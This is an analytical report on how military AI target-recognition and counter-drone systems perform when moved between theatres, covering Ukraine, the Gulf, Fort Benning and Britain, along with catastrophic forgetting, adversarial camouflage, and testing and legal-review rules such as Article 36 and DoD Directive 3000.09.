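The best-documented installation is at Prince Sultan, an air base in Saudi Arabia about 640 kilometres from Iran. Jeans (2026) reported in April, in *Exclusive-US turns to Ukrainian counter-drone tech after Iran attacks, sources say*, that Ukrainian officers had come to train American troops there in Sky Map. This Ukrainian software combines data from radars and other sensors on one screen and helps operators direct interceptor drones. A month earlier, President Trump had turned down Ukraine's offer, saying, "We don't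 need their help in drone defense."

Sky Fortress, the company behind Sky Map, began by placing more than 10,000 acoustic sensors across Ukraine, so Sky Map's record there reflects both the software and the sensors. An American base can install the software without that network, and Jeans doesn't specify which sensors feed it in Saudi Arabia. If they are mostly radars, Sky Map may receive better data than in Ukraine, or worse data about small drones flying low.

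The base also received Merops, an interceptor drone made by Project Eagle, a US company backed by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. During a test in April, one went out of control and crashed into a toilet block, according to two of Jeans's sources. The crash is weak evidence about the drone's reliability, because the report doesn't give a cause or the number of successful flights. It also doesn't count against Ukrainian technology, because Merops is an American design.

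Jeans reports no interception rate for Sky Map or Merops, and the two accounts of Khromaev's interview include none for Ukrainian interceptors, so the main result of the move is missing. Khromaev said the defence in the Gulf worked quite effectively, though at a high cost, but he was talking about the whole system, including jets and missiles. RTX makes the Coyote interceptors that the base largely used against short-range drones. It told Jeans that the interceptors had defeated "hundreds of aerial threats", a count given without the number of attempts.

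Even a rate for the whole base would be hard to interpret. Iranian attacks destroyed a radar plane there on 27 March and damaged several refuelling aircraft. If fewer drones got through in late April, Sky Map might be the reason, but so might the Coyotes, more experienced crews or fewer Iranian launches. A useful record would list every drone that came within range, which system detected it first, what the crew fired and whether it hit.

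Demand for Ukrainian help is high, but it began too early to show that the help worked. By 9 March, nine days after the war began, Kyiv had received 11 requests from the United States and countries in the Middle East and Europe, according to Khomenko. Ukraine has since signed ten-year drone deals with Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, according to The Washington Institute's *Helping the Gulf and Ukraine Build Their Counter-Drone Partnership*. The institute also mentions reasons for buying that have little to do with interception rates, including the price of American missiles and the time it takes to replace them.

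### A Ukrainian drone wins an American contest

The clearest success of a transferred system came in a trial without an enemy. In February 2026 the Pentagon invited more than two dozen companies to fly attack drones at Fort Benning, Georgia. Skycutter, a small British company, won with a score of 99.3, ahead of the Californian company Neros with 87.5, according to Axios' *U.K.-Ukraine duo beats Americans at their own drone game*. Its drone, the Shrike 10-F, was developed with SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer that produces more than 100,000 drones a month, according to Skycutter. Skycutter received a contract for more than 2,500 drones.

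The contest included long-distance and urban strikes. Axios calls the 99.3 an overall score and doesn't explain how the judges calculated it. The score might combine hits with speed, range or ease of use, so it isn't necessarily a hit rate.

The result still suggests that experience from Ukraine helped. All the entrants flew in the same contest, so the comparison is fairer than any available from the Gulf. Vincent Gardner, Skycutter's operations director, thought many rivals had brought "overengineered solutions". A manufacturer whose customers lose drones every day has a strong reason to leave out parts that fail or cost too much.

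But one winner among two dozen companies is a small sample, and other entrants may have had experience in Ukraine too. Whether drones with a front-line record did better on average would be more informative. Axios also doesn't say who flew the Shrike. If SkyFall's own pilots flew it, the score measures their skill as well as the drone, and the US Army has bought only the drone.

The winning drone also differed from the one SkyFall makes for the front. The contest rules excluded Chinese components, so the two companies redesigned it. A new motor, camera or radio can fail in ways that the original's combat record does not reveal. The Fort Benning score is better evidence about the redesigned version, but it comes from a proving ground and may not predict performance in combat. Helsing's HX-2 hit every time at Munster but missed most of the time at the front.

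The contest provides almost no evidence about AI. A pilot can fly the Shrike over a fibre-optic cable, so the drone doesn't need software to guide itself to the target. Skycutter mainly brought a good airframe to Georgia, along with knowledge of how to build it cheaply.

### Ukrainian data at a British fence

The British project to detect spies and protesters with buried fibre-optic cable transfers data from the war but no weapons. The sensor sends light down the cable and measures tiny changes in the returning light caused by ground vibrations. Software then has to classify each vibration as coming from a person, a vehicle, a digging tool or the wind.

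It is unclear how Ukrainian data will help. The Ukrainian ministry describes the Avengers Labs data as pictures, and a model can't learn to recognise the vibrations footsteps make in soil from pictures. The project may use other Ukrainian recordings, or combine the cable with cameras that identify whatever set it off. The government's announcement doesn't explain this and includes no test results.

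If the data do include vibrations, part of the task could transfer fairly well, because people have much the same weight and stride in both countries. But engineers would need to adjust the model to each site, since wet clay carries vibrations differently from dry sand. British fields may also have more people walking dogs and less ground damaged by shelling.

Interpreting the signal is harder. Near the Ukrainian front, ten people moving towards a position at night are probably soldiers. Outside a British base they may be protesters, and many protests are lawful. More recordings from Ukraine would not help, because the same footsteps can mean different things in the two places, a problem known as concept shift. The software could safely report that people are near the fence and let a guard with a camera identify them.

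Intruders at a British base are also rare. With one false alarm a day and one real intrusion a year, guards would respond to 365 false alarms for each real one, and would probably stop hurrying long before the real one came. Unlike a Gulf state in a war, the British can test this system cheaply. Volunteers could walk, run and dig near the cable in every season to test whether the software detects them, and its alarms on ordinary days would show how often it raises false ones.

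### What carried over

All four moves changed most of the conditions that could affect the result.

| | Maven to Ukraine | Counter-drone systems to the Gulf | Shrike to Fort Benning | Cable sensor to Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | From people and vehicles to tanks, including wrecks | From Russian drones to simpler Iranian ones | From Russian forces to practice targets | From soldiers to spies and protesters |
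| Environment | From desert to fields and snow | From mostly land to humid coasts with heavy rain and boats | From the front to a US Army base | From a war zone to a peacetime site |
| Enemy | From insurgents to a regular army | From mass attacks to smaller ones | From an army to none | From an army to mostly civilians |
| Operators | American analysts in both | From experienced Ukrainians to newly trained crews | Not reported | Probably British guards |
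| Infrastructure | From drone video to satellite images and cloud computing | From 10,000 acoustic sensors to a base's own sensors, jets and missiles | From front-line supply to a US site and non-Chinese parts | Buried cable; source of the data unclear |
| Result | Scores of 10–30%, then a partial recovery | No interception rate reported | 99.3 overall | None yet |

Trained models have the worst record. Maven's models lost much of their accuracy in the Philippines and again in Ukraine, and the Americans narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use there, according to *Point, click, destroy*. Many of the rejected algorithms may have been duplicates or built for other tasks, so this doesn't mean that 98 per cent of them failed in the new theatre. But even with so many models available, the team evidently still had to retrain under pressure.

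The software around the models transferred between theatres much better than the models did. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes Maven's detection models from the Maven Smart System, the platform that displays their results. Every US combatant command now uses the platform, including the one fighting Iran. Its map and approval steps work the same way regardless of what a tank looks like, and when a detector fails, an analyst can still mark a target by hand. This may explain why Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Maven "still wasn't good enough" in Ukraine, even though American officials could argue that the platform had been very helpful.

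The strongest figure in the platform's favor comes from exercises in which, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) found, about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 people, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history. The finding compares exercises with a real war, and it measures efficiency, which can be high even when some targets are wrong. The platform also needs good connections to local data. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. The platform passes on outdated records as readily as correct ones, as the strike on the school in Minab showed.

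Data seem to transfer when the objects to be recognised stay the same. Ukrainian recordings of Shaheds should give a company in the Gulf a good start in recognising the Iranian originals, though it would still need recordings over the sea. The same archive would be much less useful for recognising Chinese destroyers. The accuracy a model needs also depends on where it is used. Manson told Hendrix that the US military would probably accept more risk at sea, where a weapon that misses hits water, than in a city, where it hits civilians. This argument does not hold for every sea, because some have the busy boat traffic that Khromaev described.

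Trained people may be the most important part of a transferred system, although the evidence is mostly testimony. Oleksandr Yarmak, who commands a Ukrainian drone battalion, said that if Ukraine simply sold 10,000 or 100,000 drones to foreign buyers, most would never take off. Soldiers from his unit who were in the Middle East had told him that people there wanted to press a button or pay someone else to shoot down the Shaheds, according to Militarnyi. Yarmak favours joint production with foreign companies, so he has some reason to argue that drones alone are not enough. But his account is consistent with Khromaev's and with Maven's first deployment in Somalia, where the operators went back to the software only after the team sent someone who understood their work and helped them tune it. They had to choose, for example, whether to mark a person with an outline box or with a solid blob, which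 could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

Experts can see that boats are causing radar errors, or that a threshold is wrong, and fix the problem the same day. This makes them useful in a new theatre, but their fixes also make it harder to judge how well the system performs on its own. A base that does well with Ukrainian instructors present may do worse after they go home.

A modest trial in the Gulf could separate these effects. Ukrainian crews and newly trained local crews could fly the same interceptors against the same target drones, in random order and with an equal number of attempts. The difference in their results would measure the value of experience. The base could also record the sensor data from one attack and run it through both Sky Map and the older American software. It could then count the drones each system missed and the boats and aircraft each mistook for drones.

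## How developers respond when conditions change

An expert on site can correct a badly set alarm threshold the same day. Correcting a model that no longer recognises its targets takes longer, because someone has to find out what changed, collect examples and retrain it. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies prefer small models trained on small datasets, partly because they can retrain such models quickly and run them on cheap chips.

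### The update cycle

The cycle begins when someone notices the change, which is hard because a detector doesn't flag the targets it misses. A drop in alarms may mean that the enemy has left or that the software has stopped recognising its targets. Crews will report some failures, but a more reliable check is for annotators to mark a small sample of new footage by hand every week and compare their marks with the detector's.

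A small sample is enough to detect a large change. Suppose a detector usually finds 70 per cent of tanks but only 40 per cent of those with a new kind of armour. If the team checks 30 tanks with the new armour and investigates whenever the detector finds 15 or fewer, it will catch the drop about 90 per cent of the time. If the armour made no difference, the team would investigate needlessly only about 2 per cent of the time. But the team has to count these tanks separately. If they are one in ten of all targets, overall recall falls only from 70 to 67 per cent, which the team could easily blame on bad weather.

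The team then collects and annotates examples of the new armour, along with harmless things that resemble it, such as a lorry carrying scaffolding. Developers usually continue training the existing model on these examples (fine-tuning) because starting again takes longer. They test the result on both old and new footage and install it on the drones or servers. Installation is quick if only the software changes, but it can take much longer if the drone also needs new hardware. CSIS reports that fitting ZIR, a Ukrainian target-recognition module, to a new type of drone takes from several weeks to a month.

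The speed of updates can matter more than the quality of the model. In a hypothetical example, an enemy changes its camouflage every four weeks, and a detector's recall falls to 40 per cent after each change and rises to 70 per cent once the model is updated. If the update takes three weeks, recall averages 47.5 per cent. If it takes one week, recall averages 62.5 per cent. Even a model with perfect recall after each update would average only 55 per cent if updates took three weeks.

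### What a model forgets

When a network trains only on new examples, nothing stops it from getting worse at old ones. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

In *Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Thermal Anti-UAV Detection*, Nguyen, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) measured how much a detector that finds drones in thermal video forgot as it was trained on new data. They trained it on three public datasets in turn, testing it after each one on a fixed test set from the first. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP), which summarises precision and recall over all alarm thresholds and runs from 0 to 1. The detector scored 0.673 after the first dataset and 0.640 after the second. In the third dataset, 88 per cent of the drones are tiny and none is large. After training on it, the detector scored 0.068 and could no longer find any large drones.

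The model had learned little in exchange, since its score on the third collection peaked at 0.083. A team that tested only on the newest images would have seen that score rise and level off, but missed the continued fall in the score on older images, to 0.017. The fixed test set reveals the loss because its images and labels stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the model. If the team had replaced the test images each time, it could not have told whether the model was forgetting or the new images were harder.

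Replay, which mixes a few old images in with the new ones, helped considerably. Nguyen and colleagues kept 300 images from the first collection, 75 for each of four drone sizes, and showed the network one of them for every four new images. The score on the old images was then 0.45 when the kept images of each size were chosen at random and 0.36 when they were chosen by a more elaborate rule. The score on the new images fell from 0.083 to 0.064.

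Developers can also use distillation, keeping a frozen copy of the old model and penalising the new one when its outputs differ. The researchers used it for the second collection, and the detector kept 95 per cent of its original score. However, they did not run the same step without distillation, and the second collection resembled the first, so the detector might have kept most of its score anyway. The replay results also come from single training runs, and the footage shows mostly DJI quadcopters, so the loss could be much larger or smaller for Shaheds.

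*Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models usually forget less when only the look of the images changes than when developers add new classes. But the thermal detector had only one class, "drone", throughout, and still lost 90 per cent of its score once drones of one size were missing from the training data. The aerial-image detector in *STAR-IOD* (2026) used a method designed to prevent forgetting, but when it learned new classes, its performance still fell most on harbours and bridges, which it had detected poorly from the start.

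A fixed test set can also miss a loss of ability if it contains only the classes the developer cares about. In *Losing the name before the box*, Bui, Moon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four general-purpose detectors on narrow tasks, then checked whether they still drew boxes around everyday objects outside the new label list. Accuracy on the narrow tasks rose, but all four detectors drew boxes around fewer of the other objects. For the worst affected, the share fell from 98 to 78 per cent, and from 90 to 38 per cent when the researchers required a tighter fit.

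A company that fine-tunes a general detector on tanks should also test it on buses, ambulances and tractors. Bui and colleagues recovered part of the lost coverage in every case they tried by blending the old and new models' parameters, giving the old model a quarter of the weight. This needed no further training and reduced accuracy on the narrow task by at most 2.5 points.

### Five ways to prepare for new conditions

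Developers can also try to make a model less dependent on updates, or make each update cheaper. The main methods rest on different assumptions.

| Method | What it assumes | What it needs from the new theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Training on varied places | The new conditions lie within the range already covered | Nothing |
| Synthetic images | The images reproduce the features that matter | Knowledge of the new targets' appearance |
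| Fine-tuning on local data | The local examples resemble what comes next | A few labelled images |
| Adaptation without labels | Things look different but mean the same | Unlabelled footage |
| Warnings of unfamiliar inputs | The software can recognise what it doesn't know | A person who can take over in time |

Developers preparing for a war that has not begun have an obvious choice, which is to train on varied images. They can collect footage from more places or alter the colours, sharpness and textures of the images they have. Both can help, but no amount of variety guarantees that training covers the conditions a detector will meet, because nobody can list them in advance. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reached this conclusion in a review for Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes. Some researchers instead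 train the network to ignore which place a picture came from. This has worked less well for detectors, partly because targets fill so little of each picture that the network learns mostly to match backgrounds.

Synthetic images are useful but do not replace real ones. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues trained a detector to tell apart 15 types of military vehicle, using real photographs, simulated images made from 3D models, and pictures from an AI image generator. They tested it on 449 real photographs and scored it by mean average precision (mAP) on a scale of 0 to 100.

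| Training images | 8 real photos per type | 24 real photos per type |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and AI-generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and simulated | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

A detector trained only on the 2,250 simulated images scored 26.6, less than half the score of one trained on 120 real photographs. Simulated images helped most when real photographs were scarcest. The photographs came from the web and were mostly close-ups, so the test measured how well the detector distinguished a Leopard tank from an Abrams. It did not measure whether the detector could find either tank under a camouflage net at two kilometres.

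Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, trained detectors on 20,000 synthetic images and then on 100 real ones. This worked better than training on the 100 real images alone. Training on the synthetic images alone worked worse than training on the real ones alone for all but one type of detector. Real drones heat up unevenly, and thermal cameras adjust contrast automatically in ways the simulation did not copy. The real collections also differed because they came from different cameras, so an army with its own thermal sensors may gain less from Ukrainian footage than the number of frames suggests.

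Synthetic images can also look convincing without being useful for training. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Satellite-Based Analysis of Battle-Damaged Agricultural Fields in Ukraine* (2026) warns of this problem with images of shelled fields. According to Hofmeijer and colleagues, several studies found that adding variety improved results more than adding realism, although image generators are mostly built for realism.

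Fine-tuning on a little local data has the best evidence of the five. It helped with both military vehicles and thermal drones, and in the Ukrainian damage experiments, training on a few hundred local buildings helped about as much as training on thousands from elsewhere. But someone has to photograph the new target first, so fine-tuning always lags behind the enemy's latest change.

Adapting a detector without labels could help at a front where annotators are scarce. One common method uses unlabelled footage from the new place to recalculate the averages that a network uses to rescale its internal signals. Bui and colleagues compared this with their blending repair on one detector and two tasks. Accuracy on the tasks was about the same, but the recalculated model covered 2.2 to 4.8 points fewer of the other objects. Another method leaves the detector unchanged and uses an image generator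 to redraw each incoming picture in the style of the training data. That seems a bad idea for targeting, because the redrawn picture might not show what the camera saw. Neither method can detect a change in what a picture means, such as pickup trucks now carrying farm workers.

The last method is to warn a person when the model encounters something unfamiliar, since the model will sometimes fail. Confidence scores are a poor basis for these warnings because they often stay high when accuracy falls. Developers can instead measure how much an image differs from the training data, but false warnings soon add up. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 objects a day, 100 of them unfamiliar, and flags 80 per cent of the unfamiliar objects and 5 per cent of the familiar ones. Its operators get 575 warnings a day, and only 80 of them are justified.

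The narrow fine-tuning that Bui and colleagues studied adds another problem, because many warning systems assess only the objects that a detector has boxed and give no warning about the rest. A drone that has lost its radio link on the final approach also cannot warn its operator. The only safe response left is to break off the attack, which an enemy could trigger by painting its vehicles to look unfamiliar. Commanders would have to accept these aborted attacks to protect civilians, whose vehicles can also look unfamiliar.

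### When the enemy causes the change

Adversary adaptation is the hardest kind of distribution shift to handle because an enemy, unlike a change in weather such as snow, reacts when a model learns to recognise its tanks.

Russian crews often add cages, improvised armour and camouflage structures to their vehicles. CEPA reports that a model trained on older data may no longer recognise a tank modified this way. This is plausible because a cage changes the outline a detector has learned, but CEPA gives no recall figures comparing tanks with and without cages.

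In June 2026, photographs on social media showed Russian supply trucks painted with black-and-white stripes and swirls. Experts thought the patterns were probably meant to confuse software, since they hardly hide a truck from people, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin said the paint makes trucks look unlike the images the AI was trained on. A spokesperson for Brave1 confirmed that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and that Ukrainian developers adapt their systems in response.

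The photographs show that the patterns exist, but their purpose and effect are expert conjecture. Nobody quoted in the article had measured the effect. The stripes might even help Ukraine after it updates its detector, since few other trucks have them. Ukraine could test their effect on the current detector in an afternoon by painting one of two identical trucks, filming both from the same drone and running the detector on the video.

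Decoys cause false positives, which reduce a target recognition model's precision rather than its recall. Both armies use inflatable tanks and fake artillery. CSIS describes AI as a way to distinguish decoys from real weapons, but also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for target recognition. Both could be true at different times, because a model can learn to recognise one inflatable tank and later be fooled by a better one.

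Jamming is easier to measure than camouflage because a drone can record the strength of the jamming signal. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, according to CSIS. Software that locks on to a target from a kilometre away can take over from the pilot before the drone reaches the jammed zone. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance module, can also hold a drone's height, speed and direction until it has flown through a jammed area. These functions work around the jammers in use when CSIS did its research. Longer-range jammers could cut the pilot's link to the drone before the pilot has found a target, and retraining the detector would not restore that link.

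Jet-powered attack drones are the best-documented case. Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h, and a Ukrainian lawmaker says the newest model may reach 1,000 km/h (Mukhina, *Russia's first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*, 2026). The Geran-4 cruises at 350 to 500 km/h, and the Geran-5 has a different shape from earlier models (Militarnyi, *Ukraine Tests Four Interceptors to Counter Jet-Powered Geran Drones*, 2026). Ukraine recorded 180 jet drone launches in all of 2025, and Russia had launched 1,400 by early June 2026.

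Developers can retrain recognition software to handle the Geran-4's new shape once they have enough pictures, but retraining doesn't solve the problem of its speed. The fastest Ukrainian interceptors typically reach 300 to 400 km/h, according to ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026). Many therefore cannot catch a Geran-4 from behind, however well their software recognises it. A drone first seen two kilometres away arrives in 39 seconds at 185 km/h and in 14 seconds at 500 km/h. Volodymyr Serdiuk, who commands an air-defence unit near Kyiv, said the jets pass too quickly for his crew to get "a proper lock". Manufacturers are training AI to help guide interceptors, but they told the reporters that building enough new ones and training pilots could take up to six months.

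Russia seems to have chosen this change carefully. The Geran-4 uses speed and altitude to evade the low-cost interceptors on which Ukraine depends (Altman, 2026, *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving*). Ukraine can still shoot the drones down with missiles, but Vivdych (2026) argues in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* that the jets threaten the cheap layer of defence that keeps the whole system affordable. Three years of recordings of slow Shaheds remain useful against those drones, but how useful they are overall depends on how many Russia keeps sending.

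### Why past averages mislead against an enemy

Overall recall depends on the mix of targets, and a test set reflects the mix at the time its data was collected. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of plain trucks, 85 per cent of trucks under nets and 20 per cent of striped trucks. On a test set of 80 plain, 15 netted and 5 striped trucks, its overall recall is about 86 per cent. If the enemy then paints stripes on every truck, recall drops to 20 per cent without any change in the software.

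Ordinary distribution shift doesn't tend to produce more of the inputs a detector handles badly, but an enemy looks for those inputs. The enemy doesn't need a copy of the model, because it can paint trucks in several patterns and keep the one on the trucks that come back. Ukrainian companies encrypt their onboard software to make it hard to copy. This should also make it harder for Russia to test paint against a captured detector at home, but it can't stop Russia from counting how many trucks return with each pattern.

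Russia can lower Ukraine's overall interception rate just by sending more jet drones, because Ukraine stops a smaller share of them than of other drones. In one week of November 2026, Ukraine shot down 77 per cent of jets and neutralised 91 per cent of the others (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). The remaining 255 jets and about 70 other drones imply that Russia sent roughly 1,100 jets and 800 others, and that Ukraine stopped about 83 per cent overall. If only one drone in six had been a jet, roughly the share in April, the same two rates would have given 89 per cent.

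The rate for jet drones is unstable too. The Ukrainian air force reported a record 84 per cent on 30 September, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026), but a third of jet drones evaded interception in October, according to Katola's *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (2026). These figures do not show a clear trend because they cover different periods and the September one includes jammed drones. They also measure the whole defence, including missiles and guns, so they don't show how much AI contributed.

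A detector's lowest recall across the changes an enemy can easily make is a better guide than its average recall. The time and resources each change requires limit what the enemy can do. A crew can paint a truck in a day, while Russia needed new engines and factory capacity to send jets in large numbers. Developers can test the easy changes themselves by putting nets, stripes and cages on their own vehicles, and report the worst result. These tests will still miss changes that only the enemy has thought of.

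### When the data stop

Updates depend on a steady supply of new examples from enemy attacks. Zvook can learn a new drone's sound in about a week because the drone keeps flying over its microphones. A ceasefire would end that supply. Russia could keep changing its vehicles, drones and jammers out of sight of Ukrainian cameras, and if a new war started, developers might face several changes at once instead of one every few weeks.

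The danger would be easy to overlook because a stored model will get the same score on a 2026 test set in 2030 as it did in 2026. Ukraine could keep its test sets partly up to date with satellite images, photographs from Russian exercises and staged footage of its own vehicles with plausible modifications. It would also need to keep its annotators, who are likely to leave for other work when the fighting stops.

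A foreign buyer outside the cycle is in this position from the day of delivery, even while the war continues, because its drones contain a model of the front as it was when training ended. Contracts can require the seller to provide updates, but the seller can do so only while it has access to new data, and Ukraine keeps control of the full database. Ukraine's own dependence on a foreign supplier caused trouble in October 2026, when restrictions on US satellite services disrupted its air defence just as some units were reporting interception rates of around 80 per cent against jet-powered drones, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026). Kyiv could likewise suspend access to its data, or run out of capacity to help everyone.

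A buyer is best protected if it can retrain the model on its own, which it cannot do if the model comes in a sealed unit on a drone. Fokkinga and colleagues found that 24 photographs of each vehicle type were enough for a good score on close-ups, and a small country could plausibly collect that many in the first days of a war. To retrain the model, it would also need the training software, the old images for replay and people who have practised the whole cycle on exercise footage.

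### Recent or varied data?

People who work on the Ukrainian front tend to stress recent data. Equipment there changes within months or even weeks, and companies can train a small model on a narrow, recent dataset and replace it soon after. Hofmeijer and colleagues put more weight on varied data, because the researchers whose work they review want detectors that work in places nobody has filmed.

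Much of the disagreement over whether training data should be recent or varied comes from developers' different aims. For a drone that will fly near Pokrovsk next week, footage of vehicles filmed there last week is more useful than footage from a desert. An exported drone may sit in a warehouse for five years. By then, it will hardly matter whether its training footage came from March or August, but a lack of snow or jungle footage might matter a great deal.

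Old footage can also remain useful after conditions change. A picture of a tank without a cage is still correctly labelled, and crews can take cages off again. Limited capacity is a better reason than age to leave old images out, since a small model on a cheap chip may not be able to learn everything. Even then, Nguyen and colleagues' experiment suggests that training on new data alone is risky, and almost any developer could include 300 old images, as they did. Those images seemed to help because they covered every size of drone, so a developer short of space should keep a few examples of each kind of target and condition instead of a large sample of the most common ones.

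Ukraine's defence ministry could run an inexpensive experiment to compare the value of recent and varied data. It could train two copies of the same small model on equal numbers of frames, one using frames from the past three months and the other using frames from every season and region since 2022. It could then test both on next month's footage from the same front and on footage from a region left out of both training sets. The model trained on recent data would probably do better on the first test, and the model trained on varied data on the second. A buyer could use the size of each gap to judge how much it would lose by choosing a model built for this month's front.

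## How armed forces test AI before and during use

Frequent retraining complicates weapons approval, because an approval covers a particular version in particular conditions. If a developer retrains a drone's detector in March and the army sends it to another theatre in May, officials have to decide how much of the previous year's testing still applies.

### What each stage can catch

Developers test the model first. They run it on footage it was not trained on, simulate jamming and fly prototypes on a proving ground. Because they can repeat a test hundreds of times, this is the easiest stage to find flaws, such as a detector that misses tanks in snow.

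In an operational test, ordinary soldiers use the finished system against people playing the enemy. This can reveal that crews misread the display, or that after an hour they accept whatever the software proposes. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures may not match how a system performs in operation.

Lawyers then check whether the intended use is legal, and a senior official weighs the evidence against the need for the weapon. After that, only monitoring can find faults that earlier tests were too small to show. A fault that spoils 2 per cent of missions has only a 45 per cent chance of appearing at least once in a trial of 30 missions, but it would occur about 20 times in 1,000 missions at the front.

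| Stage | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | After a change of theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tests | Missed targets, false alarms, software faults | Crew mistakes, a real enemy's tricks | Always repeat, on footage from the new theatre |
| Operational tests | Confusing displays, too much trust in the software | Rare faults | Repeat if the enemy, sensors or crews differ |
| Legal review | Uses that would break the law of war | Errors in the test results it relies on | Reopen if targets, nearby civilians or error rates differ |
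| Approval | Evidence too thin for the risk | Whatever the file leaves out | Renew for the new conditions of use |
| Monitoring | Rare faults, gradual decline | Targets that nobody noticed | Check more often in the first weeks |

An army should run a new developer test before sending a system to a different theatre, because monitoring alone may not reveal a problem until the army has taken casualties. The test needs few resources, and its result helps show which later stages to repeat. If no footage from the new theatre exists, the army can still send the system but limit it to advising people until annotators have labelled a first sample.

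### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by international law. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Britain and Ukraine are parties to the treaty. The United States is not, but it conducts legal reviews under its own rules.

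Reviewers ask, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at a military target. The answer for an artillery shell depends mainly on its design, but for a drone that finds its own targets it also depends on the false-alarm rate and the number of civilians nearby, both of which vary between theatres. Suppose a drone mistakes one civilian vehicle in 1,000 for a military one. In an evacuated area where it passes five civilian vehicles per flight, it will raise one false alarm every 200 flights on average. Along a coastal road with 2,000 civilian vehicles, it will average two per flight. A lawyer could reasonably approve the same drone for the evacuated area and reject it for the road.

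Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances", which leaves room for approvals limited to stated conditions of use. The article doesn't mention retraining, but the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states in a 2006 guide to review modified weapons too. Lawyers can't repeat a full review after every weekly update. They could set limits, such as a maximum false-alarm rate and a list of permitted targets, and let testers clear any update that stays within them.

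It is disputed whether Article 36, which covers weapons and the "means or method of warfare", applies to decision-support systems. A state that reads those words narrowly can skip legal review before using software that proposes thousands of targets.

### The American directive

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that weapons "function as anticipated in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". An autonomous weapon, meaning one that can select and attack targets without further human input, generally also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

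A modified version needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, operational environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. Retraining or a change of theatre can therefore trigger a new review. But the directive doesn't define "substantially". Training a detector to recognise one new type of tank probably wouldn't trigger a review, and a hundred such updates could add up to a very different weapon without any one of them doing so.

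Other duties fit the update cycle well. Testers must confirm that the software "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", and must check after each change that critical safety features have not got worse. With suitable test images, this check could catch the kind of forgetting that Nguyen and colleagues found in their thermal detector. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, the senior officials must also verify that someone is monitoring changes in its operational environment, its data inputs and the way soldiers use it.

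Many current systems do not need the senior review. A drone that steers itself to a target chosen by its pilot counts as semi-autonomous and needs only the usual testing and approval. Supervised interceptors that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed drone attacks are also exempt from the review, so US forces could probably move one from Ukraine to Saudi Arabia without it. They would still have to test and monitor the interceptor. The directive does not apply at all to software that is not part of a weapon system. This probably excludes Maven, although its models have the best-documented loss of accuracy in a new theatre.

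The categories are also hard to apply. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the swarm arrives. If the drones then search for the individual tanks, it is unclear whether a human selected the targets. Some weapons that can already operate autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of how the military chooses to use them.

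In urgent cases, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing duties. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent.

More detailed guidance is recent. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developer tests and was followed that September by a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, manuals set out what testers have to do and guidebooks explain how.

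### Faster approval and a smaller test office

In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and standard methods for testing AI within 120. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), is meant to speed up adoption, but parts of it would help testers. It defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", which is a demanding standard for a system moved from one theatre of war to another. It also requires agencies to prevent companies from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval, so a supplier could not quietly install a retrained model.

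Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops. In his letter, he asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including cases caused by decision-support systems' recommendations (Gallego, 2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update was due by early September. No new text had become public by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest available, though the Pentagon may have issued another without publishing it.

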